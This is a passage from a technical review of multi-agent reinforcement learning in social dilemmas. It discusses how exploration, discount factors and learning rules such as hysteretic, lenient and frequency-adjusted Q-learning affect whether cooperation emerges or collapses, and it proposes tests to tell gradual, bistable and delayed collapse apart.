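| | Weng and Lee | Geng, Barfuss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of punishment for defection | Neighbours, if they learn to respond | The environment |
| Agents | 900 on a grid | Two |
| Value estimates | One shared network | Separate and accurate |
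| Exploration | Declines during training | Constant |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.9 in the favourable case |

The difference in the game is the best-supported explanation. If defection did not damage the environment, D(z) would always be −1, and the model's agents would cooperate less than half the time at every η. On the lattice, the later benefit of cooperating depends on neighbours' responses, which exploration weakens. In the changing environment, two agents that happen to cooperate at the same time benefit immediately from the state they preserve. However, nobody has trained Weng and Lee's shared network in such an environment, so the environment's effect on that system is unknown.

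Another possible explanation is that the values are accurate and separate, which rules out both the delays that affect ordinary Q-learning and the conflicts that Weng and Lee attribute to sharing. The Q-learners in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* reached cooperation without a separate, slower actor, so a fast critic is not necessary for cooperation in a changing environment. However, that experiment does not show whether more exploration would have helped. Weng and Lee's comparison of one network with ten does not settle the matter either.

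No one has directly tested the effect of declining exploration, but it is unlikely to explain the difference alone. Suppose the agents in Geng, Barfuss and colleagues' model start at η = 5.5 and then reduce it to 0.5. At the lower η, they move to almost full cooperation if they begin above a threshold level of cooperation, and to defection if they begin below it. With a discount factor of 0.9, they begin at 51%, just above the threshold of 47%, so they move to almost full cooperation. With a discount factor of 0.5, they begin at 48%, well below the threshold of 76%, so they end in defection. Reducing exploration can therefore lead to either outcome. This calculation assumes the agents have unlimited time to adjust at the lower η, which Weng and Lee's agents did not have.

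Weng and Lee used a higher discount factor than the one that favoured cooperation here, so the lattice result cannot be due to agents valuing future rewards too little.

Exploration can also help agents on a grid that share a value estimator. *MAPPO-LCR* (2025) describes agents that contribute to a public pool, which is multiplied by a factor r and divided among them. The agents were trained with a centralised critic and different amounts of entropy regularisation, which encourages exploration. When r was below 5, cooperation emerged once the entropy coefficient exceeded 0.01. The paper suggests that random contributions gave the critic examples of cooperation to learn from. When r was above 5, strong exploration slowed the approach to full cooperation. The game and algorithm differ from Weng and Lee's, and random choices may account for some of the measured cooperation. Still, the result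 is evidence against a general rule that exploration harms agents that share a value estimator.

### An earlier case of too little and too much exploration

Exploration had mixed effects in an earlier experiment in which agents could choose their partners. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), each agent had one network for choosing a partner and another for playing a prisoner's dilemma. The agents learned independently and saw only one another's most recent action. They used a constant ε of 0.1 when choosing partners and 0.05 when playing.

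When the researchers paired agents at random, all of them quickly learned to defect. When agents chose their partners, their behaviour went through four phases:

1. Agents defected because they had not yet learned whom to choose, so a record of cooperation brought no benefit.
2. From about episode 2,500, they increasingly chose cooperators and exploited them. Cooperators were at least chosen more often, which gave them more chances to earn rewards.
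3. From about episode 5,000, more agents retaliated against defectors, and exploitation became less profitable.
4. After about 15,000 episodes, most encounters ended in mutual cooperation, and many agents played tit-for-tat.

More exploration moved the population through these phases faster but left it less cooperative in the end. With less exploration, the population failed to reach cooperation even when Anastassacos and colleagues doubled the number of episodes. They explain that exploration benefits a cooperator surrounded by defectors but becomes harmful once everyone cooperates. The way agents chose partners adds to that harm, because an agent that defects by accident looks like a defector to others when they next choose a partner.

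The experiment tested too few exploration rates to find the best one. It also does not show how much of the decline at high exploration came from random defections and how much from changes in what agents learned.

The exploration rate that best supports cooperation may be quite low. In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026), cooperation rose slightly when agents explored a little, because occasional trials corrected early mistakes. It dropped markedly at intermediate rates, where exploration disrupted stable behaviour, and rose again towards 50% only as choices became almost completely random. The drop began at a higher exploration rate when reputations changed more asymmetrically in response to the agents' behaviour.

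## Is the collapse structured or sporadic?

Weng and Lee describe the collapse as structured and not sporadic, because mean cooperation falls smoothly across their heat map. But "structured" can mean three different things:

- Failures occur in a definite region of parameter values.
- Runs with the same settings have similar outcomes.
- Cooperation within a run ends at a predictable time.

A collapse can have one of these properties without the others. For example, harsher payoffs might steadily raise the share of runs that fail, while the particular runs that fail vary at random. The evidence that collapse occurs in a definite region is good, but averages over runs show little about whether the runs agree or when cooperation ends.

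### Where failures occur

In Weng and Lee's experiment, low cooperation filled one continuous area of the map, where exploration was strong and payoffs were harsh.

Agents that learn separately also fail to cooperate in definite regions of parameter space, though most studies of them vary the learning rate and the discount factor instead of exploration. Zheng and colleagues reproduce a phase diagram for two Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma, showing the typical outcome for each combination of parameters. High cooperation, low cooperation and full defection each occupy a separate region, with high cooperation in the corner where learning is slow and future rewards count heavily.

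*Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (2024) reports the same favourable region of learning rates and discount factors for a game in which groups contribute to a common pool, and *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) reports it for agents that also have reputations. But the region's boundaries depend on the model. In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, the pattern appears in four versions of the model, but cooperation stays high at every tested learning rate and discount factor in the version that combines adaptive exploration with asymmetric reputation changes.

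These diagrams do not show where a change in exploration makes cooperation fail. The boundary that Meylahn and Schäfer derived for two independent learners does. It lies where the smallest value gap that protects win-stay, lose-shift equals the one that protects always defecting. When D_g and D_r both equal D, this happens at

γ = 2D / [(1 − ε) × (1 − ε − εD)].

Solving for D gives the harshest payoffs at which cooperation should dominate.

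| ε | Largest D if γ = 0.55 | Largest D if γ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The threshold falls as exploration rises, as it did for Weng and Lee's shared network, although these agents share nothing.

Meylahn and Schäfer tested the formula on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning parameters. It predicted whether mutual defection would take up at least half of all rounds with a macro F1 score of about 0.95. It was much worse at predicting whether mutual cooperation would do so, with scores of 0.6 to 0.7. Near the boundary, one agent often exploited the other, and over a whole run the two spent about equal time in each role. Defection therefore stops dominating at the boundary, but steady cooperation does not begin there.

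### Why averages do not show whether runs agree

Weng and Lee report only means, which can hide differences between runs. If 30 runs have a mean cooperation rate of 0.5, the rate might be close to 0.5 in every run, or agents might cooperate fully in 15 runs and defect fully in the other 15. The standard error (the standard deviation divided by the square root of 30) would distinguish these cases. It would be about 0.01 if single runs had a standard deviation of 0.05, and about 0.09 in the split case, where the standard deviation is 0.5.

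A continuous transition does not rule out sporadic failures from random initialisation, although they argue that it does. Even if every run either cooperated or failed completely, the mean across runs would fall smoothly as long as the probability of failure rose steadily with exploration.

However, an all-or-nothing split should make the map look grainy, because with standard errors of 0.09, two neighbouring cells with the same true mean would often differ by 0.1 or more. The smooth map is therefore weak evidence against such a split. The evidence would be weaker still if Weng and Lee used the same 30 seeds in every cell, because neighbouring cells might then have similar errors.

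Their action values provide better evidence. Weng and Lee averaged the absolute gaps between these values, so gaps in opposite directions could not cancel out. At the evaluation temperature of 0.10, an agent needs an average gap of at least 0.29 to cooperate 95% of the time, or to defect 95% of the time. If half the runs cooperated that often and the other half defected that often, the average gap across runs would also be at least 0.29. At the strongest exploration it was close to zero, so the runs cannot have split this way at that level. They could still have split at intermediate exploration, where the gap was larger. Agents that always take the higher-valued action could split at any level of exploration, because even a tiny gap would determine what they do.

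### What individual runs show

Runs with the same settings can end differently if more than one outcome is stable. Geng and colleagues derive the condition for epsilon-greedy learners that have no memory and face a copy of themselves. When both copies prefer cooperation, cooperating earns this much more than defecting:

(1 − ε/2) × (R − T) + (ε/2) × (S − P)

When both prefer defection, the two weights swap. Both outcomes are stable if the first amount is positive and the second is negative. In a stag hunt with R = 8, S = 0, T = 2 and P = 1, both are stable when ε is below about 0.29. Above that, only cooperation is stable, so more exploration removes one reason for runs to end differently.

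In a prisoner's dilemma with D_g = D_r = D, both amounts equal −D, and defection is the only stable outcome. Agents that remember the last round, as Weng and Lee's do, can have several stable outcomes even in that game.

Meylahn and Schäfer tested whether such agents end up behaving alike. They simulated pairs from ten sets of starting values for 200 million rounds and compared how much time each pair spent in the main strategies. With enough exploration and fast enough learning, all ten agreed to within five percentage points. With little exploration and slow learning, they still differed at the end. At intermediate settings, the pairs seemed to converge but kept switching between long phases. Outcomes therefore depend most on chance and starting values when exploration is weak. Agreement was already harder to reach at a discount factor of 0.85, the highest they tested, and Weng and Lee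 used 0.99.

Identical agents can also end up in unequal roles. In the phase diagram that Zheng and colleagues reproduce, the two players earned visibly different amounts near the edges of the high-cooperation region. Since they had the same payoffs and learning rule, chance must have determined which earned more.

Goll and colleagues ran five simulations from each starting policy and grouped them by whether the two agents' final probabilities of cooperating added up to more or less than one. They then plotted the average of the runs within each group. Averaging all five together could have produced a path that no pair of agents followed.

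*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), which compares learning algorithms in games that mix cooperation and competition, formally tests whether outcomes fall into separate groups. It uses the dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from a distribution with a single peak. In one game, the total rewards for three related algorithms seemed to form two clusters, at roughly 2,500 to 3,400 and 42,000 to 117,000. The test confirmed two peaks for two of the algorithms but not for the third. The first seven runs had fallen mostly in the upper cluster, so the split became clear only after more runs. However, the test pooled runs with different reward settings, which could have contributed to the clusters.

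Runs can produce the same kind of pattern and still differ in total welfare. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) gave each agent a fixed role as a cooperator or defector and let it learn where to move. When both types learned at the same rate, none of the ten runs produced bands of agents that travelled together. When cooperators learned four times as fast, all ten did. In one of the two conditions with faster cooperators, total welfare had a mean of 1,783 and a standard deviation of 129, compared with a standard deviation of 1 when agents moved at random. Even ten out of ten is limited evidence of consistency, because it is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26% at the 95% confidence level.

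### When cooperation ends

The measurements Weng and Lee took after training do not show when cooperation fell. Research on pairs of learners suggests that the timing depends on what ends cooperation.

If a rare accident ends cooperation, the timing is hard to predict. Suppose the chance of collapse is the same in every step and cooperation lasts 100,000 steps on average. Then 10% of runs collapse within about 10,500 steps, and 5% last longer than 300,000. The standard deviation of the duration is as large as the mean. The collapses in *Learned Collusion* roughly fit this pattern, because they happen when a disorganised phase lasts unusually long.

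Slow drift in the values makes the timing more regular. With Goll and colleagues' settings, an agent that values cooperation at 15 and defection at 3 needs about 1.3 million rounds to correct its mistake. Each time it tries defection, the next trial becomes about 15% more likely. The total wait is the sum of many separate waits, so its standard deviation is only about a quarter of the average.

The starting policies can matter much more than this random variation. In Goll and colleagues' simulations, the pair that cooperated for two million steps was inclined to cooperate from the start. A pair that began with cooperation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.48 never settled into cooperation, and its first metastable phase ended after about 70,000 steps. Goll and colleagues note that timings vary between runs and that their model captures only the overall timescale.

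A collapse may also be temporary. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation in Public Goods Games*, studied agents on a grid, each with its own Q-table, that contributed to shared pools. They varied how much each member of a group received for every unit contributed. When this return was 0.50, cooperation dropped sharply after about 10,000 steps and approached zero. When it was slightly above a threshold of about 0.534, cooperation also dropped sharply but then recovered to a stable level. An experiment that stopped at the low point would have recorded a collapse in both cases. Li and colleagues ran their simulations for ten billion steps before measuring cooperation.

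### Tests that could settle the question

Weng and Lee's averages are compatible with three hypotheses. The first is a gradual shift, in which each setting has one stable level of cooperation that falls as exploration rises. The second is that there are two stable outcomes, and chance or history determines which one a run reaches. The third is that collapse is only delayed, so cooperation is always temporary, and exploration and harsh payoffs make it end sooner.

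| Test | Gradual shift | Two stable outcomes | Delayed collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram of runs where the mean is 0.5 | One peak near 0.5 | One high and one low peak | Two peaks, with the low one growing over time |
| Raise exploration, then lower it | Cooperation returns along the same curve | Cooperation returns later or not at all | Cooperation does not return, and falls sooner in a slower sweep |
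| Larger populations | The curve keeps its shape | The transition becomes steeper | The time until collapse may change |
| Much longer runs | Little change | Most runs keep their outcome | Low cooperation spreads to weaker exploration |

A histogram needs enough runs to capture occasional failures. If 10% of runs fail, a sample of ten has a 35% chance of containing no failures, and a sample of 30 has a 4% chance. Each run also needs a long enough measurement period. The learners in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* switch at random between cooperation and defection, so short measurements could produce two peaks even if learners in every run cooperate equally often in the long term.

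Raising exploration and then lowering it again tests for hysteresis, in which the outcome depends on past settings as well as current ones. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) gives an example with two Q-learners, each with its own exploration temperature. One player's temperature starts at 1, rises until only one equilibrium remains, and then returns to 1, while the other's stays at 2. The first player's probability of choosing its first action rises from 0.05 to about 0.997, even though both temperatures end where they started.

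Weng and Lee only lowered the temperature, so their experiment could not detect hysteresis. To test for it, a researcher would keep training one population while slowly raising the temperature and then lowering it. Slow learning can also create a gap between the upward and downward curves, so the researcher would need to repeat the sweep more slowly. A gap caused by slow learning would then shrink, while one caused by two stable outcomes would remain unless random fluctuations had time to move the population between them.

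A sharp transition can look gradual in a small population, so larger populations can help show which it is. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), the transition between defection and cooperation became sharper as the population grew. Weng and Lee's curves for three population sizes nearly overlapped, which favours a gradual shift, but their largest population was less than three times the size of their smallest.

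All three of their grids also had an even number of agents per side. Li and colleagues found that grid size affected cooperation only when that number was odd. Agents that often contributed alternated with agents that rarely did, like the squares of a chessboard, and this pattern must break somewhere on a grid with odd sides whose edges wrap around. Sharing one network also limits the test, because each run starts from one random set of network weights, and adding agents does not average out the effect of those weights.

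Longer runs would have to keep the agents learning at the final temperature, which Weng and Lee's runs did not do. If low cooperation then also appeared at weaker levels of exploration, that would support a delayed collapse. If it instead disappeared at some levels where it had occurred before, the original runs had stopped before the agents could recover.

Weng and Lee write that their public repository includes the raw simulation data. If the data contain a result for each run, anyone could draw the histograms without training new agents.

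## Which changes to learning or exploration keep cooperation alive?

Whether a remedy works depends on what causes the collapse. In a stag hunt, a partner's exploration makes cooperation look unreliable, and learners that give less weight to worse-than-expected outcomes can keep cooperating. The same learners still defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where defection is the better action whatever the partner does. Remedies for the prisoner's dilemma have to preserve the later rewards of cooperating, which exist only when the game is repeated, or limit the damage from accidental defections.

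### Learning less from bad surprises

Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, uses two learning rates. When a result is better than an agent's current estimate, the agent raises the estimate at the rate α. When the result is worse, it lowers the estimate at a smaller rate, β, because a bad result may only reflect a partner's exploration. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two limiting cases. As β approaches α, the method becomes ordinary Q-learning. As β approaches 0 and α approaches 1, it becomes distributed Q-learning, in which an agent keeps the best result of each action and ignores all worse ones.

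Suppose hunting the stag pays 5 if the partner hunts too and −5 if not, while the hare always pays 2. The partner hunts the stag in 60% of rounds, and only the current round counts. An ordinary learner values the stag at 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 and chooses the hare. For a hysteretic learner with α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the stag's value Q settles where the average rise equals the average fall:

0.6 × 0.1 × (5 − Q) = 0.4 × 0.01 × (Q + 5)

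The solution is about 4.4, so this learner keeps hunting the stag. The same equation shows how reliable a partner must be before the learner prefers the stag.

| β, with α = 0.1 | Value of the stag if the partner hunts it 60% of the time | Partner's rate above which the learner prefers the stag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary learner) | 1.0 | 70% |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 54% |
| 0.01 | 4.4 | 19% |

With β = 0.01, two agents that begin by choosing at random both come to prefer the stag, so early exploration no longer drives them to the hare. But this optimism helps only if the partner becomes reliable. If the partner continues to choose the stag only 60% of the time, the hysteretic learner still keeps choosing the stag and averages 1 per round, when the hare would give it 2.

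### Why optimism does not rescue a one-shot prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting earns at most 5 and cooperating at most 3. The table gives the values that agents without memory learn against a partner who cooperates 60% of the time.

| Learner | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Hysteretic, α = 0.1 and β = 0.01 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
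| Ignores all bad surprises | 3 | 5 |

The hysteretic learner behaves as if its partner cooperated 94% of the time instead of 60%. That doesn't help, because defection earns more against any partner. Here it widens the immediate payoff gap between the actions, since the gain from exploiting a cooperator (D_g) is larger than the loss from being exploited (D_r). If D_g equals D_r, as in Weng and Lee's games, the immediate gap stays the same.

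Optimism could still affect agents with memory by changing how they value their partners' later responses. The main tests of hysteretic and lenient learning do not cover this case, because they use games where all agents get the same reward.

### How well hysteretic learning works

The improvement in those games can be large. In the two-path game with a penalty of 100, ordinary learners took the cooperative path in only 6% of trials, while hysteretic learners took it in every trial. Matignon and colleagues then replaced the safe path's steady reward of 7 with an equal chance of 14 or 0. With this change, hysteretic learners succeeded in only 39% of trials, ordinary learners in 12%, and distributed Q-learning in none.

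The random reward misleads optimistic learners because they also give less weight to low rewards caused by chance on the safe path. With the rates used in that test, α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the update rule gives a reward of 14 or 0 an estimated value of about 9.3, although its average is 7.

Choosing β is therefore difficult. Matignon and colleagues point out that agents need to be more optimistic when their partners explore more. For example, suppose a lone stag hunter receives −20 and its partner prefers the stag but sometimes picks at random. If the partner explores at ε = 0.3, β must be below about 77% of α for the stag to look better than the hare, and at ε = 0.5, below 41%. Lowering β protects cooperation against more exploration but makes the agent overvalue any action with random rewards.

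An algorithm called recursive FMQ (frequency maximum Q-value) is designed to separate the two kinds of noise. For each action, an agent records the average reward, the best reward so far and how often the best one occurs. It then scores the action by weighting the best reward by that frequency and the average by the remainder. In the stag example, this gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, above the hare's 2. In the four-agent penalty game with random rewards, recursive FMQ succeeded in 92% of trials, compared with 14% for hysteretic learners and 6% for ordinary ones. However, it works only in games with a single state.

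### Forgiving partners early in training

A lenient learner starts out optimistic and becomes less so. It ignores most rewards that are lower than it expected while its partners are still choosing almost at random, then gives them more weight as it gains experience. *Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners* (Panait, Tuyls and Luke, 2008) extended the equations of evolutionary game theory to such agents and mapped which starting points lead to the best outcome.

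In the version by Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, each action has its own temperature T. The temperature starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% whenever the agent takes that action. A bad surprise changes the estimate with probability

1 − exp(−1/(θT)),

where θ controls how long the leniency lasts. With θ = 1, the agent learns from 2% of bad surprises at the start, 39% after taking the action about 640 times, and 95% after 1,000 times. In the stag example, it would value the stag at about 4.9 at first. If the partner still hunted only 60% of the time, this value would later fall towards 1 and the agent would switch to the hare. A hysteretic learner would never make that correction.

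Wei and Luke tuned several algorithms to each of 12 games and ran each combination 10,000 times. For four of the games, the table gives the share of runs in which the agents learned the best joint policy.

| Game | Ordinary | Hysteretic | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing game | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Climbing game, one random reward | 18% | 75% | 99% |
| Climbing game, all rewards random | 18% | 26% | 90% |
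| A game with random moves between states | 53% | 27% | 73% |

In the last game, hysteretic learners did worse than ordinary ones, so permanent optimism can do more harm than good.

Palmer, Tuyls and colleagues (2017), in *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar difference with deep Q-networks. Two agents had to carry an object together to one of two drop-off points. One point always gave a reward of 0.8, while the other gave 1 in 60% of deliveries and 0.4 otherwise, for an average of 0.76. Hysteretic agents with β at 0.7 of the normal learning rate learned to use the better point in 42.5% of 40 runs. Lenient agents did so in 75% of runs with epsilon-greedy exploration, and in all runs with a different exploration rule and the best settings.

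The update rule can explain why the hysteretic agents had trouble. With β at 0.7 of the normal rate, they should value the random drop-off point at 0.809, slightly above the steady point's 0.8. Ranking the two points correctly requires β above 0.75, but agents with β above 0.7 often failed to coordinate on carrying the object at all. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also reports that misleading random rewards can lead hysteretic learners towards worse policies.

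Researchers now use both methods mainly as a basis for newer ones. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) lists cooperative robotic exploration among the applications of hysteretic learning. It also describes a successor that combines hysteretic learning with recurrent networks, which can remember earlier observations.

### Larger updates for rarely chosen actions

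Frequency-adjusted Q-learning corrects the delay in updating rarely chosen actions. Goll and colleagues trace its use to Leslie and Collins in 2005, five years before Kaisers and Tuyls named it. If an agent chooses an action with probability π, the learning rate for that action is

α × min(b/π, 1),

where b is an extra setting between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1 and b = 0.1, an action chosen 90% of the time has a learning rate of 0.011, and one chosen 10% of the time has a rate of 0.1. Averaged over all rounds, both values move at the same speed. The cap of 1 prevents overshooting, but it also means that very rare actions still lag. An action chosen 1% of the time moves ten times more slowly than the other two.

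Frequency adjustment makes learning more accurate and removes the lasting oscillations, but it does not preserve cooperation between agents without memory in a prisoner's dilemma. Their cooperation depends on outdated values, so it ends sooner when the agents correct those values sooner. Accordingly, Goll and colleagues found no long cooperative phase in the model of frequency-adjusted learning they analysed.

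Frequency adjustment does not prevent the collapse in the stag hunt either. It leaves the steady states unchanged, so the cooperative state still disappears once the temperature is high enough. The method's main influence is through its equations, which recent theoretical papers still use to describe Q-learning.

### Labels for old experience

Deep Q-networks can also learn from outdated experiences in a replay buffer. For example, an agent may replay an early experience in which its partners exploited its cooperation, although they have since learned to cooperate. In 2017, Foerster and colleagues introduced replay fingerprints, which label each experience with information such as the exploration rate and the stage of training. The network receives the label as an extra input, so it can learn different values for different stages. When the agent acts, it uses the label for the current stage.

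Labelling stored experiences is most useful when the buffer covers a long period. Palmer and colleagues' agents needed a large buffer, with room for 250,000 experiences, because two untrained agents rarely moved the object in the same direction and often took thousands of steps to deliver it. A small buffer would have discarded the steps that led to a reward. Their lenient agents used a different label, storing with each experience how forgiving the agent was at the time. This label determined how often the experience could lower the network's estimate.

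Labels cannot separate old data from new when a buffer holds only the last 100 steps, as in Weng and Lee's test of added inputs. Agents that discard their data after each round of training do not need labels.

### When to stop exploring

Exploration can destroy cooperation that agents have already learned. Wei and Luke call this optimal policy destruction. In one run of the climbing game with random rewards, both agents valued the best action most after about 2,000 steps. Because they kept exploring, they had switched to the safe action by about step 2,500 and settled on it.

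Their lenient algorithm therefore stops exploring completely once the average temperature falls below a minimum. Agents may never discover the best action if they stop too early, or may already have lost it if they stop too late. A minimum temperature of 2 worked well in the climbing game with random rewards. But one agent may still be exploring when the other stops, so a late run of bad results can occasionally undo what they have learned.

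How quickly exploration declines can matter more than where it starts. In the penalty game, Matignon and colleagues multiplied the exploration temperature by 0.995 after every round and varied its starting value. Agents found a best outcome in 84% of trials when the temperature started at 5,000, and in 85% when it started at either 500 or 100. When the researchers varied the multiplier instead, the success rate ranged from 0% to 97%.

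Agents can also reduce exploration separately in each state. Palmer and colleagues used a rule that makes random actions less likely the more often an agent has visited a state. Slowing this decline raised the success rate from 97.5% to 100%, but added about 1.7 million steps per run.

Agents could also all explore at the same time, an idea Matignon and colleagues attribute to Brafman and Tennenholtz. An agent that isn't exploring would then never mistake a partner's exploration for a change in the partner's policy. This requires a shared signal or timetable, which fully independent learners do not have.

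All these comparisons of schedules come from games with a common reward. In a social dilemma, stopping exploration preserves whatever the agents have learned, including defection. Weng and Lee varied the amount and timing of exploration together, so their experiment does not show which schedule would best protect cooperation in a social dilemma.

### Letting reputation set the exploration rate

*Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* changes who explores. It simulates 40,000 agents on a grid, each with its own Q-table and four neighbours. Before acting, an agent observes only its own previous action. The payoffs have D_g = 0.6 and D_r = 0, so an agent earns more by defecting against a cooperator, but earns the same from either action against a defector.

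Each agent has a reputation between 0 and 100, which rises when it cooperates and falls when it defects. The exploration rate depends on how this compares with the average reputation of its neighbours:

ε = ε₀^(1 + tanh(η × d))

Here ε₀ is the baseline rate, d is the difference in reputation divided by 100, and η sets the direction and strength of the effect. With ε₀ = 0.02 and η = 1, the formula gives these rates.

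| Reputation compared with neighbours | Exploration rate |
|---|---|
| 50 points lower | 12% |
| Equal | 2% |
| 50 points higher | 0.3% |

If agents with poor reputations explore more than respected ones, they try cooperation more often, and respected cooperators rarely defect by accident. Over 100,000 rounds and 20 runs per setting, this rule produced more cooperation than a fixed exploration rate of 2%. Reversing it, so that respected agents explored more, produced less. Cooperation rose further when agents with poor reputations also gained more reputation for cooperating and respected agents lost more for defecting.

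In the main experiments, agents received a reward for their reputation as well as for their payoffs, which directly encouraged cooperation. The exploration rule had the same effects in a control experiment without this reward.

Part of the increase may still come from random choices. An agent that prefers defection cooperates in 1% of rounds when it explores at 2%, but in 6% when it explores at 12%. The rule also changes total exploration. Two agents with rates of 12% and 0.3% average about 6%, three times the baseline. A control that kept the average rate constant and measured cooperation with exploration switched off would isolate what the agents had learned.

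More cooperative actions also do not always mean more mutual cooperation. When reputation made up 60% of the reward, cooperators and defectors alternated in a chessboard pattern, and 97% of a cooperator's neighbours defected. The paper reports about 60% cooperation in this case, although its figures for neighbouring pairs imply about 50%. These cooperators earned almost nothing from the game, and their reward came mainly from reputation. When reputation made up 90% of the reward, nearly all agents cooperated.

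This test varied the amount of exploration, which most tests of remedies in social dilemmas do not. Cooperation still dropped at intermediate baseline rates, so the rule does not remove the problem.

### Taking account of how partners learn

An independent learner ignores how its behaviour changes what its partner learns, whereas learning-aware agents use that influence. Some calculate how their actions will alter a partner's next update, which requires assumptions about the partner's learning rule. Others learn slowly and observe many updates by a faster-learning partner, so they can discover which behaviour leads it to cooperate.

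Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, obtained a similar effect without either method. Their agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with D_g = D_r = 1, much harsher payoffs than Weng and Lee used. Each game lasted 100 rounds, and a recurrent network let an agent use the whole history of the game. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against fixed strategies whose probabilities of cooperating after each outcome were drawn at random. The agents had to infer from their partner's moves which kind of partner they faced.

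With this mixture of partners, agents trained by two different algorithms learned to cooperate with each other. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies or told the agents whom they were playing, both ended up defecting. Identity information also reduced cooperation in Son and colleagues' experiment on choosing partners.

Weis and colleagues tested an explanation in steps:

1. Agents trained against varied fixed strategies learned to recognise a partner's strategy and adapt to it within a game.
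2. The researchers froze one of these adaptive agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by making cooperation its best response while keeping a larger share of the reward.
3. They then trained two extorting agents against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, both within games and over the course of training.

An agent has reason to adapt during a game only if its partners vary and it doesn't know from the start which one it faces. Otherwise, its partner has no adaptation to influence. Training with varied, unidentified partners therefore restores a later benefit from cooperating, which exploration weakens in ordinary reciprocity. A long history may also help an agent distinguish an occasional exploratory defection from a strategy of defecting, which it can't do from a single round.

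When Weis and colleagues repeated the third step with a standard actor-critic algorithm, the agents moved towards cooperation at first, but in some of the five runs they later returned to mutual defection. The researchers attribute this to unstable training.

They did not test how exploration affects the result. For the actor-critic agents, they tuned the weight that encourages random choices together with four other settings, and reported only the best combination. Their other algorithm used a fixed setting for the randomness of its choices. The experiment therefore shows that agents can learn to cooperate despite highly varied partners, but not how much the learners themselves can explore before cooperation breaks down.
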